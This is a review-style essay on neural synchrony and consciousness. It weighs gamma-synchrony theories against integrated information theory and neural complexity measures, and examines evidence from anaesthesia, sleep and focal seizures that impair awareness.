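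In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard and colleagues replicated only part of the earlier result. They found an increase in synchrony in the beta band but not in the high-gamma band. Beta power fell as beta synchrony between sites rose, which confirms that power is a poor substitute for phase locking.

Two other studies support the idea that the brain keeps changing which areas synchronise. In *Rhythms of Consciousness*, a 2009 study of binocular rivalry, Doesburg and colleagues propose that the contents of consciousness at a given moment depend on which groups of neurons belong to a large-scale gamma-synchronous ensemble. Such ensembles would form and dissolve at a theta rhythm, so a person could have only one new experience per theta cycle. *Dynamic large-scale network synchronization from perception to action*, from 2018, found that gamma synchrony fell below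 baseline when people failed to detect a stimulus. The paper suggests that the brain may actively uncouple areas to keep a stimulus out of consciousness, though it also considers the possibility of an unconscious signal to stop a movement.

### Selective synchrony in anaesthetised brains

If selective synchrony were sufficient for consciousness, it should not occur in an unconscious animal. Yet much of the original evidence came from cats under anaesthesia. *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness* (Revonsuo, 1999) makes this a central objection and distinguishes two kinds of binding. Stimulus-related binding is any neural process that represents an external object as one thing, whether or not the animal is conscious. Consciousness-related binding produces a unified experience, which may involve no external object, as in a dream. Synchrony in an anaesthetised cat can explain only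 the first kind.

Later recordings confirm that anaesthesia leaves plenty of gamma activity in the visual cortex. *Superimposed gratings induce diverse response patterns of gamma oscillations*, a 2021 study, recorded from 480 sites in five anaesthetised cats facing moving striped patterns. Strong gamma oscillations appeared at 396 sites (82.5 per cent). These were oscillations in the local field potential, so the figure does not measure how many distant sites were synchronised. But the result makes it very hard to argue that gamma rhythms in the visual cortex are themselves a sign of consciousness.

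Revonsuo's objection assumes that the cats were completely unconscious, but Crick and Koch were unsure how aware a lightly anaesthetised cat might be. The objection is still strong, because to avoid it a synchrony theorist would have to hold that every anaesthetised cat with stimulus-specific synchrony has some visual experience, and there is no independent reason to believe that.

Noreika adds that gamma activity seems to increase under some anaesthetics, such as ketamine. Ketamine is a doubtful counterexample, because people often report vivid, dreamlike experiences after receiving it. The refined claim is also consistent with the results from the anaesthetised monkeys whose gamma network was spread fairly evenly over the cortex, since a uniform and steady network is not selective. The results from the cats are harder to reconcile with the claim, because the cats' synchrony changed with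 the stimulus.

### Noreika's case against gamma synchrony

Noreika argues that gamma synchrony is neither sufficient nor necessary for consciousness, partly because it accompanies a very wide range of tasks, including mental rotation and looking at unpleasant pictures, and sometimes extends across large parts of the brain. The volunteers were conscious in every condition, including the comparison conditions. If gamma synchrony made them conscious, it is puzzling that it increased in only some conditions. A defender can answer that it tracks the arrival of particular contents, but then it does not explain why the volunteers were conscious at all.

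Patients provide a more direct comparison. Noreika cites a 2014 study by Sitt and colleagues of 75 patients in a vegetative state, who show no signs of awareness, and 68 in a minimally conscious state, who show limited signs. No measure of gamma connectivity distinguished the two groups, but information shared between electrodes in the theta and alpha ranges did (alpha is roughly 8 to 12 cycles a second). The gamma measures included the phase lag index and imaginary coherence, which avoid the smearing problem by discounting synchrony without a time lag, so they could have missed some genuine synchrony. Gamma is also weak in scalp recordings. The result counts against using gamma synchrony as a test for consciousness, but it does not rule out brief, selective synchrony that differs between the groups.

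Noreika challenges the claim that gamma synchrony is necessary for consciousness by citing a 2013 study in which Castro and colleagues found almost no large-scale gamma coherence in the cortex of cats in REM sleep. This argument depends on whether cats dream in REM sleep as people do, so similar recordings from people who report a dream on waking would be much stronger evidence.

Noreika also doubts that the word experiment identified a general correlate of conscious content. Every trial also included a fixation cross, masks and a blank screen, and volunteers must have seen at least some of these. Yet global gamma synchrony rose only for visible words, so Noreika concludes that it marks contents that people expect, attend to and need for their task. This argument is weaker for the masks, because Melloni and colleagues subtracted the response to the masks alone before they compared the conditions,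 which would have largely removed any synchrony the masks produced.

A better objection is that the synchrony is too brief. If a person takes in new content four times a second and each change brings 100 milliseconds of long-distance synchrony, the synchrony is present for at most 40 per cent of the time. Experience does not seem to stop for the rest of the time. Singer agrees that such brief events cannot be the correlate of a continuous stream of consciousness, and distinguishes the processes that let a content into consciousness from those that keep it there.

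An experiment by Revonsuo's own group supports that separation. Eight people looked at a pattern of random dots that can appear either as a jumble or as a three-dimensional shape. Revonsuo reports that activity at 36 to 44 cycles a second increased between 500 and 300 milliseconds before people pressed a button to say they saw the shape. Once the shape was stable, this activity was no greater than when they saw the same dots as a jumble. The two experiences were very different, so something in the brain must have differed too, but the strength of this activity did not. The study measured power, not phase locking between areas, so it cannot rule out a lasting difference in long-distance timing.

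### Adding a requirement of scale

Synchrony theorists reply to the evidence from anaesthetised cats that selective synchrony must also be large-scale to suffice for consciousness. Singer predicts that when people are aware of something, the cortical regions that process it will join in a globally coherent state. When they are unaware of it, synchrony should stay within smaller, relatively isolated networks. Two neurons 7 millimetres apart in a cat's visual cortex could then bind the parts of a bar without the cat seeing it. Melloni and colleagues had drawn the same distinction in 2007, so theorists did not invent it in response to Noreika.

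The requirement is in some tension with selectivity. As an assembly recruits more of the cortex, fewer neurons remain outside it, and an assembly that recruited the whole cortex would be the global synchrony that the refined claim was meant to exclude. The theory must also explain the unity of experience. Someone who sees the red square and the green cross sees both in a single scene, even though the theory places them in separate assemblies.

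Nested rhythms could keep the objects apart through fast timing while a slow rhythm holds the scene together. The "red" and "square" neurons could fire at one phase of a gamma cycle and the "green" and "cross" neurons at another, with both assemblies active within the same theta cycle. A theta cycle at 5 cycles a second lasts 200 milliseconds, long enough for eight gamma cycles at 40 cycles a second. But this solution gives a widespread slow rhythm a useful role in consciousness, which rules out the claim that slow, widespread synchrony is harmful in itself. The theory would then have to explain why theta leaves the fast timing intact and the slow oscillation does not.

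A large experiment published in *Nature* in 2025 tested other theories' predictions about synchrony. The Cogitate Consortium, which Melloni helped to lead, ran it as an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on what each theory predicts. The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised while the image was visible. The consortium did not find this sustained synchrony, but it did find synchrony between frontal and early visual areas that depended on what people were seeing.

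The missing synchrony counts against integrated information theory's prediction, but it does not refute Singer and Melloni, who expect brief bursts of synchrony when new content arrives. The synchrony with frontal areas does not support them much either, because every image was clearly visible, which left no unseen images for comparison.

No experiment has yet tested the full set of conditions, which are selective, fast-changing and large-scale synchrony against a desynchronised background. Noreika allows that some form of synchrony may always be accompanied by consciousness but notes that the evidence is lacking. Researchers could test the conditions by showing people the same pairs of objects while awake and under anaesthesia, and recording from visual, parietal and frontal areas at once. If the long-distance gamma groupings still matched the objects under anaesthesia in people who later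 reported no experience, even the refined condition would not be sufficient for consciousness. If only the local groupings survived, that would support the requirement that synchrony be large-scale.

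## The view that consciousness needs a large repertoire of states

Singer's reply to Noreika shifted the explanation of the conscious state from synchrony towards complex, varied activity. *Consciousness and complexity* (Tononi and Edelman, 1998) had made a similar argument much earlier and gone further, treating synchrony as the wrong variable from the start. It held that consciousness needs both integration, the degree to which a system's parts depend on one another so that it acts as a whole, and differentiation, the size of the repertoire of distinct states the brain can enter. Seizures and deep sleep fit this view easily, because a cortex whose neurons all increase and decrease their activity together may act as a whole but has very few states available to it.

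### The dynamic core

The argument starts from the premise that even an experience of total darkness rules out a vast number of other experiences. Tononi (2005), in *Consciousness, information integration, and the brain*, contrasts this with a photodiode, a simple light sensor with only two states. When it detects darkness, it rules out only one alternative and so provides 1 bit of information.

A large repertoire cannot be enough, though, because an experience also comes as a whole. A camera chip with a million two-state photodiodes has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, but no photodiode affects any other, so the chip is a million separate devices.

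Tononi and the biologist Edelman proposed that a "dynamic core" in the brain meets both conditions. The core is a large set of neuron groups, mostly in the cortex and thalamus, that interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain over a few hundred milliseconds. Together they can enter a huge number of states. According to an abstract in the Swartz Foundation's *Toward Animal Models of Attention and Consciousness*, the hypothesis holds that consciousness results from interactions between such groups and is not a property of brain cells themselves.

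The core is dynamic because its membership changes. A group of visual neurons might belong to it at one moment and drop out the next, even if the neurons keep firing at the same rate. This could explain why the firing of the same neurons matches what an animal perceives at some times but not at others.

### Neural complexity in a system of four neurons

In *A measure for brain complexity* (1994), Tononi, Edelman and the neuroscientist Olaf Sporns had already proposed a number, neural complexity, that was meant to capture both properties at once. It builds on mutual information, the number of bits that the state of one part of a system reveals about the state of another:

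MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

H is entropy, the average number of bits it takes to specify a state. To find the neural complexity of a system X with N units, one takes a subset of k units, calculates the mutual information between that subset and the rest, and averages over all subsets of the same size. Neural complexity is the sum of these averages for every size up to half the system:

C(X) = Σ ⟨ MI(Xₖ ; X − Xₖ) ⟩, for k = 1 to N/2

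Suppose there are four neurons, each of which is either firing or silent with equal probability. Only subsets of one and two neurons matter.

If the four neurons are independent, no subset carries any information about the rest, and the total is 0 bits. If a single coin toss decides the state of all four, every subset carries exactly 1 bit of information about the rest. The average is then 1 bit for single neurons and 1 bit for pairs, so the total is 2 bits.

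Now one coin toss decides the state of neurons A and B, and a separate toss decides the state of C and D. Each neuron's state still gives 1 bit of information about the rest, because it matches the state of one other neuron. Of the six ways to pick two neurons, two (A with B, and C with D) give no information about the neurons left out. The other four include one neuron from each toss, so they give the states of both neurons left out, or 2 bits. The average over all six is 8/6, or about 1.33 bits, and adding the 1 bit from single neurons gives a total of about 2.33 bits.

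A fourth arrangement scores higher still. *A probabilistic study of neural complexity* (Buzzi and Zambotti, 2009) describes a system of three units in which any two are independent but together determine the third. For instance, separate coin tosses decide whether each of two neurons fires, and the third fires only if exactly one of them does. Adding a fourth neuron that copies the first brings the total to about 2.67 bits.

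| System | Average for single neurons | Average for pairs | Neural complexity | Weakest split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four copies of one toss | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two separate pairs | 1 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Three linked neurons and a copy | 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 1 |

Full synchrony therefore scores low but not zero, since four neurons that always match can still be in either of two states. Only a system whose parts are independent, or one that never changes, scores zero. The difference between 2 and 2.33 bits can widen as the system grows. Neural complexity is 50 bits for 100 neurons that all copy one coin toss, but about 854 bits for 100 neurons in 50 separate pairs.

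Buzzi and Zambotti also proved that a large system falls far short of the maximum if swapping any two of its units would make no difference, as in global synchrony. A high score requires units that differ in how they relate to one another, which is consistent with the cortex having specialised areas.

Neural complexity can be high in a system that does not act as a whole, although it was supposed to measure integration as well as differentiation. The last column of the table gives the lowest mutual information across any way of cutting the system in two. For the two separate pairs this is 0, because the pairs are independent. They still have higher neural complexity than four synchronised neurons.

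### Synchronised signals can receive the highest score

Coin tosses are also a favourable example, because a neuron with two states can share at most 1 bit. Recordings such as the EEG produce continuous signals, and two identical continuous signals share an unlimited amount of information in principle. Zamora-López, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, work out what happens when researchers estimate neural complexity from correlations, as they often do. If every pair of signals has a correlation of 1 − δ, with δ very small, the mutual information between k signals and the rest is roughly

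MI ≈ ½ log [ k(N − k) / (δN) ]

The measure grows without limit as δ shrinks towards zero. It rises steadily with the strength of the connections and is highest when the whole network is synchronised. By this measure a hypersynchronous cortex would be the most complex, the opposite of what Tononi and Edelman needed. Noise keeps real correlations below 1, and researchers can sort continuous signals into a few discrete levels, but whether a seizure or a waking brain scores higher may then depend on how they process the data.

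Zamora-López and colleagues offer a different measure of complexity, based on how widely the correlations between pairs of regions vary. It is 0 if all pairs are equally correlated, whether at 0 or at 1, and highest if the correlations spread evenly over the whole range. They applied it to models based on the wiring of a roundworm, cats, macaques and humans. In every model, complexity vanished when the connections were very weak or so strong that the network synchronised, and it peaked in between. A comparison with the brain activity of 21 resting people suggested that the human brain operates near the peak its wiring allows.

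This supports the general idea that order and disorder both limit complexity. But the measure uses correlations averaged over time, so it captures how varied the relations between regions are rather than how many states the brain passes through. The comparison also included no unconscious people.

### Integrated information theory

Tononi developed the dynamic core into integrated information theory, which addresses both the missing test for unity and the reliance on correlation. In the 2005 version, consciousness corresponds to a system's capacity to integrate information, and Φ (phi) measures that capacity. To calculate Φ for a set of elements:

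1. Divide the set into two parts, A and B.
2. Replace the outputs of A with random noise, so that A sends every possible pattern to B. Measure how many bits of B's response depend on what A sends.
3. Do the same from B to A, and add the two results. The sum is the effective information between the parts.
4. Repeat this for every way of dividing the set, and find the division with the lowest effective information after a correction for the size of the parts. The effective information across this weakest link is Φ.

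Injecting noise turns a measure of correlation into a measure of cause and effect. Suppose an outside signal makes four neurons fire together, but the neurons have no direct or indirect connections to each other. Their synchrony is perfect, yet injecting noise into one would not change the others, so Φ is 0. Two separate pairs of neurons also have a Φ of 0, however strongly the partners affect each other, because neither pair affects the other.

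A set of elements forms a "complex" if its Φ is above 0 and it is not part of a larger set with higher Φ. Tononi treats the complex with the highest Φ as the seat of consciousness, and uses small computer models to explain why some parts of the brain matter more than others. A network of eight elements with varied connections reached 74 bits. Three tightly knit modules of eight elements each, with few links between them, reached only 20 bits per module and 5 bits as a whole. The cerebellum resembles the modular network, which would explain why damage to it barely affects consciousness even though it probably contains more neurons than the cortex. In another model, a single element sent signals throughout a 61-bit complex, much as the brainstem does to the cortex. The complex that included this element had a Φ of only 10 bits, so the element could influence consciousness without being part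 of its basis.

These models illustrate the theory but do not test it, since they are far simpler than the structures they represent. Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a whole brain, because even a system of 100 elements has about 6 × 10²⁹ possible divisions. Neural complexity has the same problem, so the brain-imaging study *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation* averaged over 10,000 randomly chosen divisions of its regions. Sampling works reasonably well for an average, but it could easily miss the single weakest link that defines Φ.

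The step from experience to physics is also disputable, because even if every experience is unified and informative, it does not follow that everything with those properties is conscious. Tononi accepts that any physical system that integrates information would have some degree of experience. Someone who finds that implausible can still accept the narrower claim that a human brain loses consciousness when its repertoire of integrated states shrinks.

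### How a repertoire could shrink in sleep and seizures

Tononi describes two ways in which deep sleep could reduce integrated information. One is that neurons respond poorly to input during the silent phase of the slow oscillation, so consciousness would resemble short pieces of a film with blanks between them. This explanation is incomplete, because it seems to predict flickering consciousness rather than the absence of consciousness that many people report after early deep sleep.

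The other mechanism does better. In computer simulations of part of the visual cortex and thalamus, different disturbances produced different responses in the waking mode. In the sleep mode, the neurons still responded, but the effects of a particular disturbance soon disappeared, and the whole network switched into its active or silent phase regardless of the disturbance. In the extreme case, the network has only two states, all firing or all silent, so its repertoire is worth 1 bit, like that of the four neurons that copy one coin toss. Experiments that stimulate the sleeping cortex can test this directly.

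Tononi suggests that in absence seizures, very high, nearly synchronous activity leaves neurons few ways to vary independently. In 2005 he based this on unpublished simulations. Later work on simple artificial networks supports part of it. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* examines networks of AND-gates, which fire only if all their inputs fire. Integrated information was highest at intermediate firing rates, low when every gate was silent, and zero in one example where every gate fired.

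A firing AND-gate is more informative by itself than a silent one, because it fires only if all its inputs were active. If every gate fires, however, the gates taken separately already determine the previous state, and considering them together adds no information. This may be relevant to the tonic phase of a convulsive seizure, but the explanation relies on hyperactivity, not synchrony, and real neurons in a seizure do not all fire all the time.

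The recent study *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* measured Φ from the spikes of neurons in the visual cortex of rodents. Φ was lower in non-REM sleep than in waking, and the drop was especially clear when the neurons fell silent. The result held whether the researchers grouped neurons by cortical layer or at random. Tononi's account predicts this drop, but measurements from a small local circuit are weak evidence about whether the cortex as a whole still acts as one system. A drop during silence is also unsurprising on almost any theory.

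Φ depended heavily on the time window and was highest for windows of 40 to 50 milliseconds, about two gamma cycles at 40 cycles a second. If this is the relevant timescale for consciousness, the exact position of a spike within a gamma cycle matters only insofar as it changes what the circuit does over a longer period.

### Counting connections in seizures and sleep

Φ is so hard to calculate that researchers have looked for simpler ways to estimate a brain's repertoire. Guevara Erra, Mateos and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a statistical mechanics of consciousness*, counted the ways a given number of connections could be arranged. They used recordings from nine people, four to study seizures and five to study sleep. Some recordings came from the scalp or electrodes inside the skull, and others from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity.

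For each person, the team measured phase locking between every pair of sensors at a chosen frequency. They called a pair "connected" if its phase locking exceeded the average for that person when awake with open eyes. If p of the N possible pairs are connected, the number of possible arrangements is

C = N! / ( p! (N − p)! )

The entropy they report is the natural logarithm of C. Four sensors have six possible pairs, or links, and the number of arrangements for zero to six links is 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1. There are most arrangements with three links and only one with all six, so the counts form an inverted U. A typical MEG recording had 144 sensors and 10,296 possible links, which produce the same shape on a much larger scale.

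In generalised seizures, synchrony was higher than normal, too many pairs were connected, and entropy fell. One patient remained alert for the first 10 seconds of a seizure, and entropy stayed near normal during that time, then fell once the seizure had spread and the patient stopped responding. Entropy also stayed near normal in another patient, whose seizure never became generalised.

Entropy was lowest in the deepest stage of sleep, while in REM sleep it was usually close to its waking level. The reason for low entropy in sleep varied with frequency. At 8 cycles a second, some sleepers had low entropy because synchrony was too weak and too few pairs were connected. If deep sleep can have low entropy because of too little synchrony at one frequency and too much at another, these results do not support a simple claim that too much synchrony abolishes consciousness.

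The method itself produces much of this pattern. The threshold is the average phase locking in the alert state, so about half of the pairs will usually exceed it in that state, and the number of possible arrangements is highest when exactly half are connected. A state whose average synchrony is clearly higher or lower will score less. If the team had taken the threshold from deep sleep, deep sleep would have scored near the top of the curve. Guevara Erra and colleagues acknowledge that their choice gives the alert state the maximum entropy. They obtained similar results with a threshold based on randomised signals, but random signals then had the highest entropy.

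The count is also limited because it depends only on the number of links. A brain that kept the same three links for four minutes would score 20, the same as a brain that went through all 20 arrangements. The measure therefore restates average synchrony as an inverted U and does not show which patterns occurred. People who were awake with their eyes closed, and so certainly conscious, sometimes scored as low as people in deep sleep. In one case this was because the alpha rhythm raised synchrony at 8 cycles a second.

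Guevara Erra and colleagues also calculated Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how hard it is to compress a sequence into repeated patterns. They applied it to the table of connected pairs, so the result does depend on which pairs are connected. Complexity fell from 0.7 to 0.2 in one generalised seizure but stayed at 0.61 in the patient whose seizure did not fully generalise. In two sleepers with electrodes inside the skull, it fell from above 0.8 when they were alert to 0.05 or less in deep sleep. But in one person's scalp recording, it was 1.07 in both states.

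Mateos, Wennberg and colleagues (2017) came closer to measuring a repertoire in a follow-up, *Consciousness as a global property of brain dynamic activity*. They studied 27 people, including two in a coma and ten healthy controls. They recorded which pairs were connected in successive one-second windows and calculated the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the sequence of patterns. This measure can distinguish sequences that have the same counts. For example, the strings 01010101 and 11010001 both contain four ones, but their complexities are 3 and 4 because the first repeats itself.

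This complexity fell in coma and in generalised seizures, most clearly at low frequencies. In one patient, a seizure began about 320 seconds into the recording and generalised at about 350 seconds. Complexity at 5 cycles a second dropped only after the seizure had generalised, when the patient also lost consciousness.

In sleep, by contrast, complexity was consistently lower than in waking only at low frequencies. In the sleeper whose results Mateos and colleagues show, it was lower at 3 cycles a second but not at 8 or 35. A sleeping brain can therefore keep changing its pattern of connections from one moment to the next. The researchers suggest that their measures may reflect healthy brain dynamics "rather than consciousness as such".

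That is a problem for anyone who equates consciousness with varied activity, but less of one for Tononi. Lempel-Ziv complexity is high for random sequences, so it measures differentiation without integration. Neither study measured how parts of the brain affect one another or collected sleepers' reports of their experiences. The results are compatible with integrated information theory but give it little specific support. Singer could explain the results equally well, since the refined synchrony claim also predicts that awareness peaks at an intermediate level of synchrony.

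### Where the two views disagree

The refined synchrony claim and integrated information theory both imply that a brain in global synchrony loses consciousness, so seizures and deep sleep cannot show which is right. The two theories explain the loss differently. Singer holds that the brain creates its states through selective synchrony, which global synchrony rules out. Tononi holds that consciousness depends only on the repertoire of causal effects, and that synchrony is one of several mechanisms that might enlarge or reduce it.

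Tononi therefore calls synchrony neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness. Absence seizures are the evidence that it is not sufficient. The evidence that it is not necessary is that recordings of single neurons in higher visual areas show little synchrony in conscious animals. That evidence is fairly weak, because recordings from a few neurons can miss a rhythm that a whole population shares.

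A thought experiment separates the two views more clearly. Suppose surgeons cut every connection between a person's neurons and then used electrodes to make each neuron fire exactly as it had a minute earlier. The selective synchrony would remain at every scale and frequency. If such synchrony were sufficient for consciousness, the person would be conscious, but on Tononi's theory they would not be, because no neuron would affect any other and Φ would be 0. A synchrony theorist could reply that the synchrony has to arise from the neurons' own interactions. That requirement is sensible, but it makes causal structure part of the theory.

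In the opposite case, a brain's neurons affect one another in a great many ways through their firing rates alone, with no consistent timing between them. Tononi would count this brain as conscious if its Φ were high enough, but a theorist who considers selective synchrony necessary for consciousness could not.

Supporters of integrated information theory have nevertheless used synchrony as evidence. They predicted it in the Cogitate Consortium's experiment because they expected areas in one complex to interact continuously. The prediction failed, but the theory's central claim is about causal effects, which synchrony can indicate only indirectly.

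A practical test would be to disrupt gamma timing in an awake person without changing firing rates. Singer would expect this to impair perception, while Tononi would expect impairment only if the disruption also changed how neurons affect one another. In a real brain it probably would, because a neuron's response depends on whether its inputs arrive together. Removing synchrony would then also shrink the causal repertoire, so both theories would predict the same result.

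## Does excess synchrony cause the loss of awareness in focal seizures?

A focal seizure starts in one part of the brain, most often in the temporal lobe, at the side of the head. Some focal seizures impair awareness and others don't, and because both kinds can occur in the same patient, researchers can compare them within one brain. Surgeons place electrodes inside many of these patients' skulls to find where the seizures begin. The recordings show that synchrony between distant brain areas tends to be higher in seizures that impair awareness. One group of researchers thinks the synchrony causes the impairment, while another thinks the impairment occurs because the seizure switches off the systems that keep the cortex awake.

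### An upper limit on synchrony

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when widely separated brain areas share it, which makes it available for speech, memory and decisions simultaneously. The most important of these areas are the association cortices of the frontal and parietal lobes, which combine information from several senses. These areas can share information only if their activity is coordinated, so the theory implies that consciousness fails when they are too poorly coordinated.

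Bartolomei and Naccache (2011), in *The Global Workspace (GW) Theory of Consciousness and Epilepsy*, argue that conscious processing fails when there is too much synchrony as well as when there is too little. They suggest that excessive synchrony makes the network's activity too uniform to represent anything. If so, conscious processing requires a level of synchrony between a minimum and a maximum.

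Singer and Tononi also think that global synchrony abolishes consciousness, but the workspace account is more specific about where synchrony is harmful. Synchrony within the temporal lobe should matter little as long as the frontal and parietal areas can still exchange information. The account also predicts that awareness will fail abruptly once synchrony passes some level. But this upper limit came at least partly from seizure recordings, so they are not an independent test of it.

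### Thalamus and parietal cortex in temporal lobe seizures

The main evidence comes from a 2009 study by Arthuis, Naccache and colleagues. They recorded temporal lobe seizures in 12 patients through depth electrodes, thin probes with a row of contacts along the shaft. The contacts lay in the temporal lobe and in more distant regions, including the parietal cortex and the thalamus, a deep brain structure that exchanges signals with almost the whole cortex.

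The team measured synchrony with the nonlinear correlation coefficient h², which indicates how well one signal predicts another:

h²(x → y) = 1 − Σ (y − f(x))² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

Here x and y are the two signals, ȳ is the average of y, and f is the curve that best predicts y from x. The coefficient is 0 if x does not help to predict y and 1 if the prediction is perfect. Researchers calculate it for a range of time lags and keep the highest value, which allows for a delay between the signals.

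Suppose x takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 while y takes the values 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The ordinary correlation is 0, but h² from x to y is 1 because y is always the square of x. h² is 0 from y to x, because a y of 4 could equally well mean that x is 2 or −2. So h² detects relations that ordinary correlation misses, but it does not measure timing alone. Two signals whose strength rises and falls together can have a high h² even if their cycles do not line up.

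Arthuis and colleagues devised the Consciousness Seizure Scale to score awareness. It runs from 0 (no alteration) to 9 (complete alteration), and its criteria include whether the patient responds, pays visual attention, knows that a seizure is happening, behaves appropriately and remembers the episode. Researchers usually treat a score of 0 or 1 as preserved consciousness, 2 to 5 as a moderate alteration and 6 to 9 as a profound one (El Youssef, Jegou and colleagues, 2022, *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity*).

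In seizures with moderate or profound alteration of consciousness, activity in the inner temporal lobe became more strongly correlated with activity in the thalamus, the lateral parietal cortex and the posterior cingulate, an area on the inner surface of the brain. Scores were worse when the thalamus and cortex were more synchronized. Arthuis and colleagues proposed that excessive synchrony overloads the structures that support conscious processing, and they can no longer handle incoming information.

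The scale measures more than awareness, so a high score may mean that the patient had no experience, had an unusual one or forgot it. A seizure in the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, could raise the score by making the patient forget an experience. Cavanna and Monaco (2009), in *Brain mechanisms of altered conscious states during epileptic seizures*, stress that focal seizures can change what a person experiences as well as how responsive they are.

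### What a graded relation adds

*Alteration of global workspace during loss of consciousness* looked for the same relation in 29 seizures that began in the parietal lobe, in ten patients. It used h² to measure synchrony among six brain regions. Seventeen of the seizures caused a profound alteration of consciousness. Average synchrony differed between the preserved, moderate and profound groups (p = 0.008) and was highest in the profound group. The relation between synchrony and the consciousness score was nonlinear (p = 0.0021), which suggested a threshold, as the workspace account predicts.

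A graded relation between synchrony and loss of awareness is better evidence of causation than a contrast between seizures with and without awareness. The two groups of seizures can differ in many ways, any of which might explain the contrast. Another cause could explain the graded relation only if it also increased with the loss of awareness.

The extent of the seizure is one such cause. A seizure that spreads to more of the brain will probably raise synchrony between distant areas, and it will also disrupt more of the functions that awareness depends on. This problem is worse for parietal seizures because they begin in the association cortex. High synchrony there may simply show that the seizure is disrupting an area the patient needs.

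Data from Dheer, Pati and colleagues (2018), in *Ictal and Post Ictal Impaired Consciousness due to Enhanced Mutual Information*, show how much spread can matter. They scored 23 temporal lobe seizures in 11 patients on the same scale, but immediately after each seizure rather than during it. Leaving out one seizure that never impaired awareness, the seven that developed into convulsions averaged 6.7 and the other 15 averaged 4.0. Duration does not seem to explain the scores, since the longest seizure (280 seconds) scored 0 and the shortest (51 seconds) scored 8.

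Dheer and colleagues measured synchrony by mutual information. They classified every three successive samples of a signal by their order from lowest to highest, which gives six possible patterns. They calculated how much the pattern at one electrode revealed about the pattern at another, then combined the results for all electrode pairs into one number. Where the seizures began, mutual information was significantly higher in the second half of the seizure than in the first only in the beta (p = 0.03) and gamma (p = 0.003) bands. Phase synchronisation rose significantly only in the gamma band, and coherence did not rise significantly in any band. The electrodes least involved in the seizure showed no significant rise on any measure.

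This fits the idea that fast synchrony builds up as a seizure goes on, and 18 of the 22 seizures that impaired awareness left measurable impairment afterwards. But comparing the two halves of a seizure cannot show that more synchrony means less awareness, and some individual seizures went the other way. In one patient, two seizures were recorded with the same electrodes. Combined mutual information in the beta and gamma bands stayed below 4 throughout the first seizure. In the second, it was almost always above 4 and sometimes reached 20, but the patient was more impaired after the first, with a score of 6 compared with 4.

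That pair is hard to reconcile with any simple rule linking the amount of synchrony to the loss of awareness. It does not refute the workspace account, because the team had no electrodes in the thalamus or parietal cortex, where Arthuis and colleagues had found the relation. The lower score might also reflect a faster recovery after the second seizure.

### A seizure that turns off arousal

A seizure confined to the temporal lobe can make people unresponsive, even though that lobe is not usually considered essential for consciousness. To explain this, the neurologist Hal Blumenfeld and colleagues propose the network inhibition hypothesis, in which the seizure suppresses arousal systems deep in the brain and the rest of the cortex then falls into a sleep-like state without having a seizure itself.

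Recordings from patients support the last step. *Slow and fast cortical cholinergic arousal is reduced in a mouse model* describes fast seizure activity in the temporal lobe alongside slow waves of 1 to 2 cycles a second in frontal and parietal cortex. In rats, neurons alternate between firing and silence during such waves, much as in deep sleep.

Work in rodents has begun to identify the steps between the hippocampus and the cortex. *Lateral septal inhibition of nucleus basalis through direct and indirect pathways* concerns a route through the lateral septum, a small region whose neurons mostly inhibit their targets, including the nucleus basalis. The nucleus basalis supplies much of the cortex with acetylcholine, a chemical that helps keep it awake. The hypothesis now holds that a seizure both inhibits arousal systems directly and reduces their normal excitation. *Decreased cholinergic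 neuronal firing in a mouse model of temporal lobe seizures* reports that the neurons that release acetylcholine fire less during these seizures.

The hypothesis can also explain some of the evidence for excess synchrony. Slow waves that cover much of the cortex are a form of large-scale synchrony, and Arthuis and colleagues did not separate their signals by frequency. If arousal fails and tall slow waves appear in several areas at once, h² between those areas could rise as a result of the lost arousal rather than as a cause of it. This would not explain the increases in the beta and gamma bands that Dheer and colleagues found, but those were confined to the area where the seizure began.

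The loss of signal complexity is similarly ambiguous. El Youssef and colleagues studied 36 temporal lobe seizures in 16 patients and measured permutation entropy, which is close to 1 when the possible orderings of successive samples are equally common and 0 when only one occurs. The further entropy fell, the more awareness was impaired. A drop of 0.135 separated all nine seizures with preserved consciousness from all 20 with profound alteration, although the researchers chose this cut-off using the same seizures. The drop was mostly limited to the temporal lobes when awareness was preserved, but extended to association cortex in both hemispheres when it was profoundly altered.

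El Youssef and colleagues take this to support the workspace account, among other theories. But permutation entropy is calculated for one electrode at a time. With three samples per pattern, a smooth slow wave consists almost entirely of two patterns, steadily rising and steadily falling, so its entropy is about log 2 / log 6, or 0.39, whether or not other areas are synchronized with it. A cortex in a sleep-like state would therefore lose complexity too.

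### Slow waves with and without awareness

The largest comparison of seizure types supports the arousal explanation for some seizures but not others. Juan and colleagues recorded from 3,386 electrodes in 41 patients and found sleep-like slow activity in the cortex when a focal seizure impaired awareness without a convulsion. But when patients lost consciousness before a seizure developed into a convulsion, slow-wave activity had fallen, and high-gamma activity had risen in temporal cortex and towards the back of the brain.

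Seizures therefore cannot abolish awareness only by putting the cortex into a sleep-like state. For convulsive seizures, Juan and colleagues point to increased cortical activation and neuronal firing. High-gamma activity was also especially synchronous at deep sites when the convulsion began, but consciousness had already been lost by then, so this synchrony cannot explain the loss. Different seizures probably impair awareness by different mechanisms.

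Slow waves can also occur in patients who remain aware. Gorska-Klimowska, Grobbelaar and colleagues (2024), in *Different Signatures of Loss of Consciousness During Focal Seizures and Natural Sleep*, compared 18 periods of sleep with 34 seizures that impaired awareness and 23 that did not. When awareness was impaired, slow-wave activity at the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes increased about as much as in deep sleep, but it increased less in several frontal areas. When awareness was preserved, slow-wave activity at the same junction increased more than in sleep.

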